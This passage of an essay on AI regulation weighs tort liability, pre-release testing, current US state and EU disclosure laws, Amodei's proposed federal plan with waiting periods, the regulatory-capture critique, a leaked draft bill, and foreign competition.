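Liability is least effective against a catastrophe that comes without warning. It could even remove the small accidents that would serve as warnings. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes that developers might work hard to prevent those accidents without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. Courts also can't easily compensate anyone for political disinformation, or for a release that pushes rivals to hurry.

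### Testing before release

If the worst harm might come without warning, a government has to act before it happens. It can require tests and block the release of any model that fails them. Officials then need to know which tests predict danger, which is harder than counting deaths afterwards.

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 8 of them but also wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the safe ones, or about 50. If delaying each safe model costs society $1 billion, testing is worthwhile only if a dangerous model would do more than about $6 billion of damage on average. An engineered pandemic would easily exceed that amount, but a chatbot that flatters people could not. The numbers are invented, but they suggest reserving the power to block models for catastrophic risks.

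Nuclear power shows how regulation can go wrong. Weil says that US rules, after Congress strengthened them in 1974, almost entirely stifled the industry's development, although nuclear power has proved much safer than coal or gas. If utilities burned more coal as a result, the rules probably caused deaths. Weil still thinks AI needs tighter control than this history might suggest, and doubts that any list of rules would be enough, because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe.

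The strength of a testing rule also depends on whether the testing agency has enough staff and equipment to finish on time. Under a framework proposed in 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would test models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that CAISI could not block a release under this framework, and that developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline.

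### What the law requires now

Most current AI law requires developers to disclose risks but doesn't charge them for the harm they cause. Amodei, whose company supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois, described them in June 2026 as transparency laws. He also asked for technical testing like that done on aircraft. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explain the state laws, and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models...* (2026) describes the European Commission's powers.

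| Law | Main requirements or powers | When it applies | How it changes incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days | Since January 2026 | Disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 | Disclosure, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
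| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar disclosure, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | From January 2027 | Disclosure and outside checks |
| EU AI Act | Incident reports; the Commission can evaluate models and restrict their sale | Commission's powers since August 2026 | Disclosure, testing and fines of up to 3% of global turnover |
| EU product liability rules | Compensation for people hurt by defective software | From 9 December 2026 | Strict liability |

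Disclosure can make the other tools work better. Incident reports give insurers the claims history they lack, and an audit could help a business tell a safe model from a risky one. But New York's $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so it will deter a large developer only if the bad publicity costs much more than the fine.

The EU's fines are large enough to matter. A fine of 3 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, at the third-quarter rate, would be about $2 billion. That is roughly what an incident would have to cost the developer for the $100 million safeguard in the earlier example to pay for itself. However, the Commission can impose the fine only if the developer has broken the Act and the Commission finds out about the incident.

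A regulator may not always find out about AI incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the duty to report them depends on an unclear definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

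The EU's new liability rules are closer to what Weil wants. They treat standalone software as a product (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Injured people will have to show that the software was defective and caused their injury, but not that its maker was careless. The rules don't include Weil's extra charge for a catastrophe that might have happened.

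### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a US law that would require much more than disclosure. Developers would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and the government could block its release or internal use. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, adds that outside evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" to developers' safety work.

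The other two parts of the plan are a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry and a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a developer could use a much more capable model to help build the next one. The waiting period would cover automated AI research, which tests before public release would miss.

Anthropic has started to do some of this voluntarily. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will try a 14-day wait of its own. The legal wait would be four to six times as long. Much of what a developer loses by waiting goes to its rivals, so each company would lose far less if all of them had to wait. This is a good economic argument for a law, even if every developer cares only about profit.

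David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. He argues that testing and assessment are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that businesses building many small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take less than a tenth of 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, but half the revenue of a company that takes in $100 million.

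A law can avoid much of this by exempting small companies, as New York's does for developers with revenue of $500 million or less. But a small company's model can also be dangerous, especially if anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. Sacks would rather rely on product liability and market pressure, and objects to an approval process that would replace liability. An approval process and liability can work together, though, and liability does little to deter a small company that couldn't pay for a disaster.

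Lobbying can also make rules too weak. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster might not have qualified, because such an unlikely danger is hard to call imminent.

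The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic promised to revise the bill after safety advocates objected (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that federal law should mainly set a minimum and let states go further in most areas.

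The October draft is better evidence of the danger of lobbying than the November plan, because the plan's waiting periods and blocking powers would restrict Anthropic itself. People can support regulation without trusting the companies that ask for it. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) supports regulation but warns against leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. Legislators could reduce the problem by having the government choose and pay the testers. Anthropic's draft would have let developers pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

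### Rivals the rules don't reach

A US law wouldn't bind a Chinese developer that never sells in the United States. The essay on Schneier's website argues that China's success with models anyone can download shows that pledges to scale back deployment are futile. It recommends instead that companies pay their energy and environmental costs, and that governments build their own models, as Swiss public institutions did with Apertus.

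If the nearest rival not covered by the law is six months behind, a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up a third to a half of that lead, and a few such waits could use up all of it. The loss would be smaller than this in practice, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Amodei would protect the lead by restricting China's access to chips and data centres and by making it harder to steal or copy American models.

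How much foreign competition weakens a domestic law depends on the kind of harm. A rule against overcharging households for electricity works whatever China does. The risk of a shared catastrophe, however, also depends on foreign developers. Suppose American developers create 80 per cent of that risk and a law halves the amount they create. The total falls by 40 per cent, and the risk from foreign developers would have to triple to cancel the gain. That could happen if the law drove the leading researchers abroad, but a delay of a few months seems unlikely to cause such an increase.

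Weil suggests a treaty under which countries would enforce each other's court judgments on AI, but doubts that the United States and China would agree to one. Paying for protective tools doesn't depend on such an agreement. A system that detects a new virus early helps people whether the model that helped design it was built in the United States or China.
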